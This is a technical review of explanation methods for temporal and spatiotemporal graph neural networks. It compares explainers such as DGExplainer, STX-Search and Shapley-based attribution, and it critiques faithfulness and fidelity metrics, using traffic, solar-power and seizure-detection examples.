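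"Time" in this method means the time of the forecast, so the method can show that a neighbour influenced the evening forecasts, but not whether the neighbour's reading from five minutes earlier or the one from an hour earlier was responsible. Holding the hidden state fixed can also mask an influence entirely. If the two-step forecaster stores B's first reading, 6, in its hidden state, disturbing only the second reading can't lower the forecast, so B appears irrelevant.

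### One large graph and a mask over time

Hu and colleagues combine all the snapshots into one static graph. Their algorithm copies every node for each time step, gives each copy a new number, and records its original node and time step. For example, four series over two steps become eight nodes. A static explainer (PGExplainer in their experiments) scores the edges of the combined graph, and the method uses the record to map those edges back to their time steps. Because the combined graph has no edges between steps, the explainer gets information about their order only through the model's predictions.

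A long sequence makes the search space so large that the optimization may not converge. The method therefore first picks out the key time points. The model turns each snapshot into a vector, eₜ, before a second component reads the sequence of vectors. A mask value mₜ between 0 and 1 mixes each vector with the average vector ē over the whole dataset:

êₜ = mₜeₜ + (1 − mₜ)ē

Steps with high mask values count as important. Using the average snapshot is meant to keep the altered sequence similar to the training data, since a model's output on an out-of-distribution input may be arbitrary. But the average may not resemble any real snapshot, for example when half of the snapshots show free-flowing traffic and half show a jam.

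Masking over time comes from work on time-series models without a graph. Dynamask (2021) learns a mask value for every series at every step and replaces masked readings with a local average of the same series. This avoids implausible jumps but can miss the importance of a constant series. If a series stays at 6, its local average is also 6, so masking it changes nothing even when the forecast depends on its level. TimeX++ (2024) and other later methods do more to keep the altered series realistic. None of these methods can score edges, so applying them to a graph network requires a second method for the graph.

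Hu and colleagues allow attention weights to replace the mask in models that use attention over time, as all three models in their experiments do. When these weights replace the mask, the choice of time points has the same weaknesses that attention weights have as explanations.

After explaining single predictions, DGPExplainer groups the important pieces of the snapshots into a few typical patterns, or prototypes, and generates a sequence of prototypes to represent each class. To test it, the researchers built 1,000 artificial sequences containing three shapes (a house, a wheel and a grid), where the order of the shapes determined the class. An explainer that ignored order could not have described the difference between these classes.

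The generated sequences had the right shape in the right place 93% of the time, compared with 28% for the better of two methods adapted from static graphs. The other, XGNN+, explained one class with an empty graph because the model assigned empty graphs to that class with high probability.

The model assigned 93% of DGPExplainer's sequences to the intended class. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the method generates several candidates and keeps the one the model assigns most clearly to that class. DGPExplainer recovered 62% of the six possible orders. The maximum was 67%, because three of the orders share a class and the method outputs only one sequence per class.

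On brain scans from 667 people, the sequence for autism showed weaker connections around the posterior cingulate cortex, as earlier studies had found. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model, which was right for only 71% of people.

### Passing relevance backwards

Another approach, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the parts that produced it, working back layer by layer to the input. It was originally for image classifiers. *DGExplainer* (Liu, Xie and Shen, 2025) extended it to a snapshot model that passes messages within each snapshot and then feeds the results to a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent layer.

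At each step, this layer computes

new state = z × old state + (1 − z) × candidate

where z is a gate between 0 and 1, and the candidate depends on the current input and the old state. Suppose z is 0.75, the old state is 0.8 and the candidate is 0.4. The new state is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the new state has a relevance of 0.7, the old state receives 0.6 and the candidate 0.1. The method then divides the candidate's share between the current input and the old state, and repeats the procedure for the previous step. Once every time step has its share, the same kind of rule carries the relevance back through the graph layers to the nodes.

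This takes no optimization, but someone has to derive the rules for each type of layer. The rules also treat the gates as constants, so an input that mattered mostly because it opened or closed a gate may get too little credit.

The method gives every feature of every node a positive or negative relevance score at each time step. To rank the nodes, it averages the absolute values of these scores over the features. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether a road raised or lowered the forecast, and the averaged scores no longer add up to the output.

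Liu and colleagues tested DGExplainer on four link-prediction datasets and two datasets of highway traffic, PeMS04 and PeMS08. In the main test, they blocked the top-ranked fifth of the nodes and measured the effect, with a larger effect counting as better. These are the traffic results for five of the ten methods:

| Method | PeMS04 | PeMS08 |
|---|---|---|
| DGExplainer | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.44 | 0.27 |
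| DyExplainer | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Saliency | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.24 | 0.19 |

DGExplainer came first on one dataset and second on the other. In a randomized version of the test, DyExplainer was slightly ahead on both. But when the researchers added random edges to the graph, DGExplainer's scores changed the least of all ten methods on both traffic datasets.

Saliency, the oldest and simplest method in the table, beat GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX on both traffic datasets. This may be because gradients already pass back through every time step of a recurrent network, so saliency needs no special treatment of time. Liu and colleagues judged DGExplainer's maps of PeMS04 the most reasonable they compared, but they were assessing plausibility rather than faithfulness.

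### Searching over past events

Explainers for event models often look for a small set of past events that is enough to reproduce the prediction. T-GNNExplainer (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, to remove events until the set is small enough. A small trained network guides the search towards promising removals.

Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) criticize T-GNNExplainer's design in *STX-Search*. By default, it considers only the 25 most recent events, although an older event may matter more. Its search tree also treats each order of removal as a separate branch, so it has six paths for removing the same three events, all with the same result.

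STX-Search uses simulated annealing instead. It starts with a random set of events, swaps one event for another, and keeps the new set if it scores better. It sometimes keeps a worse set too, with probability

exp(−increase in loss / temperature)

The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 1% per round. At the start, the search accepts a set that is worse by 0.1 about 90% of the time. After 500 rounds, that chance is less than one in a million. Accepting worse sets early helps when two events matter only together, because the search can keep the first until it finds the second.

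The search has three stages. The first looks for events that reproduce the model's output. The second also accounts for the events left out, using the ratio of two measures: fidelity-plus, the change in output when the explanation is removed, and fidelity-minus, the change when only the explanation is kept. The third adds a reward for smaller explanations.

Anwar and colleagues explained 100 predictions from each of two event models, TGAT and TGN, on records of Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. About 250 past events could influence a typical prediction. For TGAT on Wikipedia, the full version of their method, STX-Search, found sets of 37 events on average that reproduced the model's raw output to within 0.0006. T-GNNExplainer's average error was 0.23, even with 100 events. A version of STX-Search with a fixed explanation size did less well. On Reddit, its error was 1.05 for both models, compared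 with 0.31 and 0.17 for TempME, which scores small recurring patterns of events.

The very low errors show that the search works, but they are weak evidence that the model relied on those events, because the search minimizes the error that the test measures. There are also about 10⁴⁴ ways to choose 37 events out of 250, and the set has to match only one number, so many unrelated sets could match it by chance. This is a version of the hindsight bias that Schlichtkrull and colleagues found in GNNExplainer. The ratio of fidelity-plus to fidelity-minus is also weak evidence. It reached 95,978 in one test, but a ratio can be this large simply because its denominator is close to zero.

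GRExplainer, the method of Li and colleagues, generates an explanation instead of searching for one. It puts the nodes around a prediction in a sequence, and a recurrent network processes the sequence and determines which earlier nodes each node should connect to. The sequence follows time for event models and works outwards through the graph from one node for snapshot models. Each node can connect to only a limited number of earlier ones, so the computation grows with the number of nodes rather than edges, and the explanations tend to be connected. With a snapshot model, GRExplainer still explains each snapshot separately and then combines the results.

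Li and colleagues report that GRExplainer improved fidelity-plus by 35,440% over the best earlier method for TGN on data from online courses. The scores were 1.777 and 0.005, so the percentage is huge mainly because the earlier method scored almost zero. On two snapshot datasets of Bitcoin users, GRExplainer scored about the same as GNNExplainer applied to each snapshot, with 0.620 against 0.624 on one dataset and 0.890 against 0.875 on the other.

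For TGN on the course data, putting the events in random order raised the running time from 885 to 3,129 seconds, but the accuracy of the explanations changed little and sometimes improved slightly. Using the order of events seems to have made the method faster but not more faithful.

The printed loss functions of STX-Search and GRExplainer each seem to contain a sign error. STX-Search adds its ratio to a loss that it minimizes, although a higher ratio is supposed to be better. GRExplainer subtracts the gap between the explanation's prediction and the original one, which would reward a larger gap. The code may well be correct, but the signs are worth checking before implementing either method from its formulas.

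### Shapley and Owen values

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) gives every past event a signed score, which shows how much the event contributed and in which direction, unlike an explanation that only returns a set of events. Each event is a player in the Shapley calculation. To value a group of events, the method replaces every event outside the group with an average event, which joins the same two nodes but has average features and a typical time gap. This keeps the graph connected. The group's value is the model's output after this replacement minus its output when all events are replaced. Like SubgraphX, the method samples groups rather than evaluating all of them. It then fits a linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

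A second explainer divides each event's score among the event's features, its timing, and the information that its source node passes on from elsewhere in the graph. It uses Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The Owen values of the parts add up to the event's score, which their ordinary Shapley values need not do. For example, a transfer with a Shapley value of 0.30 might have Owen values of 0.25 for its timing, 0.05 for its amount and 0 for the sender's earlier activity. The same mathematics could be applied to ECG readings grouped by lead, so that each lead's score was the sum of its scores over time, but the experiments cover only event models.

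Sussek and Heindorf built an artificial dataset to isolate the effect of time. A TGAT model had to predict the current time step from a small graph in which every feature was zero. It predicted the step accurately, even though TGAT receives only the time elapsed between events, which was always 1, and so should have been unable to tell time steps apart.

The event-level explainer consistently gave a high score to an event that joined two nodes, H and B. The feature-level explainer attributed most of this score to the information H passed on, although H had no earlier events and its features were all zero. The researchers then inspected the code and found that when a node has no neighbours, this implementation of TGAT adds dummy events dated to time zero. The attention weights must add up to 1, so if there are only dummy events, they receive all the weight. Because dummy events are dated to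 time zero, the time elapsed since one gives the model the current time.

This is unusually good evidence for an explainer, although it comes from a single case in a small artificial graph. The surprising explanation led the researchers to a specific fault, which they confirmed by reading the code rather than by using another explainer or a fidelity score.

On the standard datasets, the new explainers did best on most measures, often by small margins. The results also depended on how the researchers removed events. For TGAT on the course data, T-GNNExplainer ranked last of four methods on one fidelity score when the researchers deleted the events outside the explanation, and first when they replaced those events with average ones.

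Sussek and Heindorf's event-level explainer took about 1.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 110 seconds for T-GNNExplainer. TempME took 1.1 seconds but first required hours of preparation. Sussek and Heindorf's feature-level explainer takes about 50 seconds per event, so they apply it only to the three highest-scoring events.

### An application to solar power

Most of these tests use artificial graphs or links between web users. *Explainable Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks for multi-site photovoltaic energy production* (Verdone, Scardapane and Panella, 2024) uses a multivariate time series. Its network forecasts the next 24 hours of output at 31 simulated solar plants from the previous 24 hours of power, temperature and wind speed, and from the hour and month. Edges join nearby plants, and the weather data are reconstructed for each location.

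GNNExplainer explained the forecasts using one mask value for each plant, measurement and hour, for a total of 31 × 3 × 24 = 2,232 values. A second mask, over the edges, has no time dimension, so it can show that an edge mattered but not when.

A plant's own past was the most important input to its forecast. Across 50 forecasts for one plant, the other plants that mattered most were at an intermediate distance, which Verdone and colleagues attribute to moving weather. Daytime hours mattered more than night-time hours, and temperature mattered more than past power output.

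The paper does not test whether these plausible findings are faithful, and the way the mask works may have produced some of them. The mask pushes inputs towards zero. Solar output at night is already zero, like D's reading in the four-series forecaster, so masking it has no effect, and the method could hardly have ranked it as important. The researchers also rescaled each series so that zero was its lowest value. Masking the temperature on a warm afternoon therefore pushes it towards the lowest temperature in the data, a drastic change that could make temperature look more important than it is.

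The forecasting results also suggest caution about the explanation. Adding temperature to a model that used only past power reduced the squared error by 7%. Adding the month to a model that already included temperature, wind and hour halved the remaining error. These figures compare models trained with different inputs, so they don't contradict the explanation of the final model. But the explainer did not mask the hour or the month, so it could not have shown that either was important.

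### What each method returns

The methods answer different questions, and many of them work only for models that predict classes or links.

| Method | What it returns | Continuous forecasts | Type of model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Dependencies between nodes during a period | Yes, but records only whether the forecast changed | Snapshot |
| DGPExplainer | Edges at key time steps, and a typical sequence for each class | No | Snapshot |
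| DGExplainer | A score for each node at each step | Yes | Snapshot |
| Dynamask | A score for each series at each step | Yes | Time-series models without a graph |
| T-GNNExplainer | A set of past events | Designed for links | Event |
| STX-Search | A set of past events | In principle; tests cover only event data from Wikipedia and Reddit | Event |
| GRExplainer | A connected group of edges or events | Tests cover only links | Snapshot and event |
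| Sussek and Heindorf | A signed score for each event and its parts | Yes, on artificial data | Event |
| GNNExplainer, as used by Verdone and colleagues | A score for each node, measurement and step, and one for each edge | Yes | Snapshot, with a fixed graph |

Fidelity needs to be defined with some care when a method is extended to forecasts. For regression, Anwar and colleagues define it by the distance from the true value rather than from the model's original forecast. If the model forecasts 2.5 and the true value is 3, a set of events that yields 3 would count as perfect, even though it doesn't reproduce the forecast it is supposed to explain.

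A counterfactual explanation of a traffic forecast also requires deciding how large a change counts, because a forecast has no classes to switch between. In the two-step forecaster, suppose the target is a forecast of 2 instead of 2.5. Lowering both of A's readings from 2 to 1 achieves this, and so does lowering both of B's from 6 to 3. Changing just one reading of either series has no effect. The first option is the smaller change, but a traffic engineer may prefer the second to learn how a neighbouring road affects A. A counterfactual should also be physically possible, which rules out sudden jumps between neighbouring time steps.

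STExplainer and GINTRIP, which are often listed as temporal explainers, handle continuous forecasts, but both are self-explaining models that learn to explain their own forecasts during training. Hu and colleagues describe STExplainer as a traffic-prediction model that uses attention to learn from a spatial graph and a temporal graph separately. A road operator who already has a forecaster can't use STExplainer or GINTRIP to explain it.

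## What can be proved about faithful explanations

A proof can settle questions about explanations that experiments cannot, such as whether an explanation with certain properties can exist. Most existing proofs concern static graphs or models with no graph, and each holds only under its own assumptions.

### Perfect faithfulness and the size of an explanation

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters it. An explanation that meets both conditions is strictly faithful.

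Whether a strictly faithful explanation exists can depend on what removing an edge means. In the four-series forecaster, the forecast of 2.5 for A depends on the edges from B, C and D. If removing an edge means setting its message to zero, the edges from B and C are strictly faithful, because D's message is already zero, while removing either or both of the other two lowers the forecast. If it means deleting the edge and recomputing the mean, no set of edges is strictly faithful. Deleting the edge from B or D alone changes the forecast, so a sufficient explanation has to include both. But deleting both leaves only C, whose value of 3 equals the original mean, so the forecast is still 2.5.

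Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation with a perfect score on one faithfulness metric can get the worst possible score on another. These metrics average the change in output over some distribution of altered graphs. The second metric's distribution can put all its weight on a single altered graph that leaves the explanation intact but changes the prediction. The proof requires only that such a graph exists and that each metric uses finitely many alterations.

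Real metrics differ less, but still enough to change rankings. On an artificial benchmark of two self-explaining networks, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78 when the test could swap in parts of other graphs. When the test only deleted edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. These gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the reversal alone is weak evidence.

Common necessity metrics also fail to penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. Fidelity-plus removes the whole explanation at once, so if the explanation contains every important edge, adding irrelevant ones leaves the score unchanged. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges instead, so that adding irrelevant edges lowers the chance of deleting an important one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from 30% to 90% of the edges, the score on their metric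 fell from 54 to 34, while a randomized version of fidelity-plus rose from 18 to 21.

One theorem concerns injective networks, which never give the same output for two different inputs. It assumes a two-class prediction and tests that only remove parts of the graph. If the network labels a single node using L rounds of message passing along edges, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within L steps of that node, and if it classifies a whole graph, it is the whole graph.

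The proof has two cases. If an explanation leaves out anything whose messages reach the output, altering that part must change the output because of injectivity, so the explanation isn't sufficient. If the explanation includes everything whose messages reach the output, nothing outside it can affect the output, and removing anything inside it changes the output.

Such an explanation depends on the graph and the number of layers, but not on anything the network learned. For an injective seizure detector with 19 electrodes, it would include every electrode and every edge, for every patient. A short explanation of such a network has to be approximate, and its user has to decide how much error to allow, for example a change of at most 0.01 in the seizure probability when the rest of the graph is altered. The theorem cannot be used to choose that number, because under it an edge that changes the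 probability by 0.3 counts the same as one that changes it by a billionth.

Self-explaining networks can avoid this result if they select the same part of the graph even when the rest changes, and predict from that part alone.

### Explanations that fit more than one model

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* defines a "trivial explanation" as the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction. It proves that two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations wherever their predictions agree.

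The proof compares two rules. One outputs "yes" if the graph has at least one edge, and the other outputs "yes" only if every node has an edge. The smallest subgraph that preserves the answer is a single edge with its two end nodes when both rules output "yes", and a single node when both output "no".

Suppose an edge joins two electrodes whenever their signals are strongly correlated. The first rule then raises an alarm if any two electrodes are correlated, and the second only if every electrode is correlated with at least one other. During a generalized seizure, both rules raise an alarm and both get the same explanation, a single pair of electrodes. That explanation would not show a neurologist that the second rule would miss a seizure confined to one region.

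An explainer that keeps all 19 electrodes and removes only edges would distinguish these two detectors, but it still could not distinguish some other pairs of rules. For example, Schlichtkrull and colleagues' rule outputs "yes" when black edges outnumber blue ones, and another rule could output "yes" when there is any black edge. When both rules output "yes", one black edge is enough to preserve the answer, and when both output "no", no edges are needed. A better search would therefore not remove the hindsight bias that Schlichtkrull and colleagues found in GNNExplainer, because a single black edge is the smallest subgraph that preserves a "yes" prediction.

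Under the stricter definition of a prime implicant explanation, every larger part of the graph that contains the explanation must also give the same prediction, and no smaller part of the explanation may have this property. The explanation is still one edge for the detector that responds to any pair, but for the other detector it must reach every electrode, which takes at least 10 edges, so the two detectors are now distinguishable.

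The two kinds of explanation are the same for positive predictions that depend only on the presence of a pattern, such as accounts passing money in a circle. Searching for the smallest subgraph is reasonable in these cases, but much riskier when the prediction depends on a count, a comparison or a condition that must hold everywhere in the graph.

Prime implicants can grow with the graph, and finding or checking them generally means examining all possible subgraphs, which is infeasible for large graphs. They can also fail the test of necessity. For example, if a detector responds to any correlated pair and a recording has many, deleting the one pair in the explanation doesn't change the prediction. The explanation's necessity is then zero, and so is its overall faithfulness.

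*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* also proves that common training objectives for self-explaining networks lead to trivial explanations if the network is perfectly accurate and each edge is either fully included in the explanation or left out. The researchers expect this result to extend to many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but do not prove it.

### What the Shapley axioms leave open

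Shapley values and Integrated Gradients owe much of their appeal to the axioms they satisfy. Besides completeness, these include a rule that an input the function ignores gets a score of zero. Another rule is that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that the Shapley value is the unique solution to a set of axioms for a given game, but that turning a model into a game requires choosing what the model receives when an input is absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a catalogue of four different "Shapley values" that result from such choices.

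Even with a fixed baseline, the scores cannot always show how the output would respond to a change in one input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. The proof assumes that the baseline lies some distance from the actual input and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions. The class of networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, meets this second condition.

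Two models that use only B show why. Let B's reading be 6 and its baseline 0, so that completeness fixes B's score at f(6) − f(0). The first model's forecast rises steadily from 0 at B = 0 to 1 at B = 6. The second model's forecast also starts at 0, but it rises to 2 at B = 3 and then falls to 1 at B = 6. B scores 1 in both models, yet a slightly higher reading would raise the first forecast and lower the second, so someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess which way the forecast would move.

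The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, none of which used graphs, on tabular and image data. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came close to random guessing on questions like this one. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

The scores are still correct, because B accounts for a difference of 1 from the baseline in both models. But it is a mistake to use them to predict the effect of a small change in B, which is easier to find by changing B and rerunning the model.

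### Exact attribution in polynomial networks

*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the network to remove the numerical error in Integrated Gradients. Aumann–Shapley attribution extends Shapley values to continuous inputs, and it gives the Integrated Gradients formula when computed along a straight path from a baseline.

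Their network, PolyGIN, replaces ReLU with the activation

σ(z) = z + θz²

where θ is a learned parameter. Every other operation that affects the score is linear, so each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial. After L blocks, the output has a degree of at most 2ᴸ, and its gradient along the path has a degree of at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, needs only m points to integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. So 2ᴸ⁻¹ points are enough. For the four-block network in the experiments, that means 8 points, after which only rounding error remained.

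PolyGIN's accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of a matched standard network on four of five static-graph datasets, and 0.7 points above it on the fifth. But the guarantee does not hold for ReLU, attention, batch normalization or softmax probabilities. The gates of a recurrent network would also break it, so it does not cover most spatiotemporal networks now in use.

Exact integration also does not determine which baseline to use or change what the score means. For example, this activation can produce f(x) = 0.75x² − x. With a baseline of 0, the exact attribution at x = 1 is −0.25. The slope at x = 1 is +0.5, so a small increase in x raises the output even though x has a negative score.

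### Two series that always move together

Removing an input is hardest to define when another input carries the same information. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) includes an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The model returns X₁ and ignores X₂, but a model that returned X₂, or the average of the two inputs, would make the same predictions on all the data.

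The Shapley values depend on how the calculation fills in an absent series. Conditional removal infers its value from the series that are present. Marginal removal draws the value from the series' overall distribution, regardless of the others. When both series equal 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the scores for X₁ and X₂ are:

| Model returns | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
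|---|---|---|
| X₁ | ¼ and ¼ | ½ and 0 |
| X₂ | ¼ and ¼ | 0 and ½ |
| The average | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

With conditional removal, the unused series X₂ gets credit because knowing X₂ reveals X₁. Adding X₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its credit is the mean of ½ and 0, which is ¼.

A test that removes one series at a time can make the opposite error. If it removes X₁ and fills it in from X₂, the output stays at 1, so a model that uses only X₁ appears not to use it.

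Janzing and colleagues favour marginal removal because the inputs cause the model's output, however those inputs are related in the world. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise describes marginal removal as an intervention on the values that enter the model, not on the things they measure. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland opposed it because it tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as X₁ = 0 with X₂ = 1 in this example. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice of removal method a catch-22.

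Marginal removal has the stronger case as a way to judge faithfulness because only it, of the two, distinguishes the three models, although it relies on out-of-distribution inputs. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest stating which kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect. For example, the model that returns X₁ depends on that series, but X₁ adds no information once X₂ is known, so a model retrained without X₁ could be just as accurate.

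Medical and financial data contain many series that nearly duplicate others, and some that can be calculated exactly from others. In a standard ECG, lead II is by definition the sum of leads I and III. Removing any one of the three and filling it in from the other two restores it exactly, so each would look unused when tested alone. If one of two neighbouring traffic sensors fails, a model that reads only that sensor will go wrong, while a model that reads only the other will not. Two share classes of one company move almost together, so an analyst who learns that one of them drove a forecast shouldn't infer that the market treats them differently.

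Retraining can change which copy the model uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same for all models, and rank every pair. If one model relies more on X₁ and another more on X₂, a fixed ranking of the two inputs is wrong about one of the models. Both models exist if swapping the two inputs leaves the data distribution unchanged and the class of models contains the swapped version of each model. The swapped model is then equally accurate, with the two inputs' attribution scores exchanged.

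In some graph networks, neither copy can dominate. If all series share the same parameters and the two copies occupy equivalent places in the graph, swapping them cannot change the output. This guarantee does not hold for networks that learn a separate vector for each series or learn the adjacency matrix.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which makes interchangeable inputs tie. The average is useful for learning what a training procedure tends to produce, but a customer who contests a bank's decision needs an explanation of the one model that made it.

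### How often trained models meet the conditions

None of these proofs shows how often its conditions hold in practice. Whether the injectivity condition holds depends partly on the activation function. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) analyses the step that adds up transformed messages from a node's neighbours. With smooth activations such as tanh, this step is injective for almost all weights if it has enough neurons. For three neighbours with 12 readings each, 73 neurons are enough. With ReLU, no finite number is enough for arbitrary real-valued readings.

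Even with a smooth activation, a network that compresses many continuous readings into one probability must give some different inputs the same output. The theorem of Azzolin and colleagues can still apply to a particular recording, because its proof only needs every permitted removal to change the output. ReLU can block a message completely, so this condition may hold for some recordings and not others. Wider ReLU networks seem better at telling inputs apart. In tests by Amir and colleagues on 600 static graphs, ReLU networks with one feature per node failed 17 times to separate graphs that a standard test can separate, and those with 100 features never failed.

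Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but only tested models without a graph. The developers of a spatiotemporal network could check for them by counting how many single-edge removals leave the output unchanged across a sample of recordings, and by retraining with different random seeds to see whether correlated series swap places in the ranking.

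## Tests that remove nodes and edges

If an explanation identifies the edges that drove a prediction, removing those edges should change the prediction, and removing everything else should not. Most evaluations of graph explainers use this idea because it requires no known correct answer. Their results depend on how the tester removes an edge and on whether the model's output is still meaningful for the remaining graph.

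### The standard scores

Let p(G) be the probability that the model gives to the class in question for graph G. The two standard scores are averages, over a set of test graphs, of

fidelity-plus = p(G) − p(G without the explanation)

fidelity-minus = p(G) − p(the explanation alone)

A high fidelity-plus suggests that the explanation is necessary, and a low fidelity-minus suggests that it is sufficient. Some papers use the absolute value of each difference. Others replace each probability with 1 if the model predicts the true class and 0 if it does not.

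The characterization score combines the two. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) traces it to a 2022 evaluation framework, and *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives it as a harmonic mean:

characterization = 2 × fidelity-plus × (1 − fidelity-minus) / (fidelity-plus + 1 − fidelity-minus)

Suppose a detector gives a recording a 0.9 probability of containing a seizure. The probability falls to 0.3 when the explanation is removed and to 0.8 when only the explanation is kept. Fidelity-plus is then 0.6, fidelity-minus is 0.1, and the characterization score is 0.72.

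Some papers mix up the two names. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) swaps the definitions in an appendix. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) has the heading "Remove" above the formulas that keep only the explanation. In the seizure example, swapping the scores lowers the characterization score from 0.72 to 0.16, so a good explanation looks bad. Checking the formulas before comparing numbers from different papers can prevent this mistake.

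Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, compare the probabilities of all classes at once:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(f(G) ‖ f(G′)))

G′ keeps only the top-ranked quarter of the nodes, edges or features. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes, where p is the original probability and q the new one. The score is 0 when the predictions are identical and approaches 1 as the difference between them grows. For the seizure detector, which has two classes, a change in probability from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.036. Like fidelity-minus, this score only tests whether the explanation is sufficient.

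### Graphs unlike the training data

The main objection to these scores is that removing nodes or edges tends to create out-of-distribution inputs. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) give the example of molecules that cause mutations. Chemists attribute the effect to a nitro group, which has only two edges. To compute fidelity-minus for this correct explanation, a tester must input those two edges alone, although the model learned from whole molecules.

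For one molecule, the researchers compared the correct explanation with a deliberately wrong one that differed from it by 10 edges. Keeping only the correct explanation lowered the probability by 0.627, while keeping only the wrong one left it almost unchanged. The wrong explanation also scored higher on fidelity-plus, at 0.697 compared with 0.619.

They also describe a classifier that outputs "yes" if a large graph contains a ring through all its nodes and has a normal number of edges. The ring is the correct explanation, but on its own it has too few edges, so the classifier outputs "no" and fidelity-minus takes its worst possible value.

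When removing nodes or edges changes the output, the cause may be that the model has lost evidence it was using or that the remaining graph is unfamiliar. The score does not show which, and this is a problem for a test of faithfulness even though the output on an unfamiliar graph is still the model's output. Researchers have proposed three main remedies.

### Retraining

GInX-Eval, by Amara and colleagues, trains the model on the reduced graphs so that it is tested on the kind of graph it was trained on. An explainer first ranks the edges of every graph. The method deletes the top 10% from all training and test graphs, continues training the model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. The score at each level is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the explainer found edges the model needs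 to predict accurately.

A second score, EdgeRank, adds up the increases in the first score, giving more weight to earlier ones. Explainers therefore score better if they rank the most informative edges first.

On artificial graphs whose class depended on a planted shape, deleting irrelevant edges lowered the original model's accuracy. Those edges carried no information about the class, so the drop was entirely an out-of-distribution effect, and it disappeared after retraining.

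Across six graph-classification datasets, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer were no better than a random ranking by this measure, while GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did comparatively well. Ordinary fidelity had ranked the gradient methods above those two. But this measure is a weak basis for ranking explainers, because on every dataset but one, a random ranking lowered accuracy about as much as the correct explanation did. This is partly because random deletion also breaks up the informative patterns.

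The method needs 10 rounds of retraining for each explainer, and Amara and colleagues repeated each round with five random seeds. On the slowest dataset, a round took 291 seconds, which comes to about four hours per explainer. They recommend the method for validating other metrics rather than for routine use.

A more basic problem is that retraining produces a different model. If the original model uses only one of two duplicate ECG leads, a model retrained without that lead can learn to use the other, with no loss of accuracy. The test therefore measures how much information about the class is found only in the removed edges, which may differ from what the original model used.

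Retraining can also leak the class label. If an explainer removes one kind of pattern from seizure recordings and another from normal ones, the retrained model can identify the class from the gaps alone.

The test by Zhang and colleagues depends even less on the original model. They train new networks to focus on the nodes an explainer selected and measure how much this improves accuracy on data that differ from the training data. This is meant to test whether explanations capture real causes in the world, so an explainer that correctly reported a model's reliance on a spurious pattern would score poorly.

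### Random partial removal

Robust Fidelity, the remedy of Zheng and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and makes smaller changes to the graph, so that the altered graphs stay close to the original. Its version of fidelity-plus deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1, measures the drop in the predicted probability, and averages the result over 50 random draws. Its version of fidelity-minus keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with a probability of 0.9.

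To test the scores, the researchers damaged correct explanations by known amounts and checked whether fidelity-plus fell as the damage grew. A perfect score would have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. For a graph convolutional network (GCN) trained on the molecules, ordinary fidelity-plus had a correlation of −0.19 and the robust version −1.00. The robust version's correlation was between −0.99 and −1.00 in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model.

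In the eighth combination, the ordinary and robust scores all ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model generalized poorly on this dataset. But its test accuracy was 97%, so a user would have had no obvious warning.

The robust scores took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the ordinary ones, but that is still little time compared with retraining. They don't correct for explanation size, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

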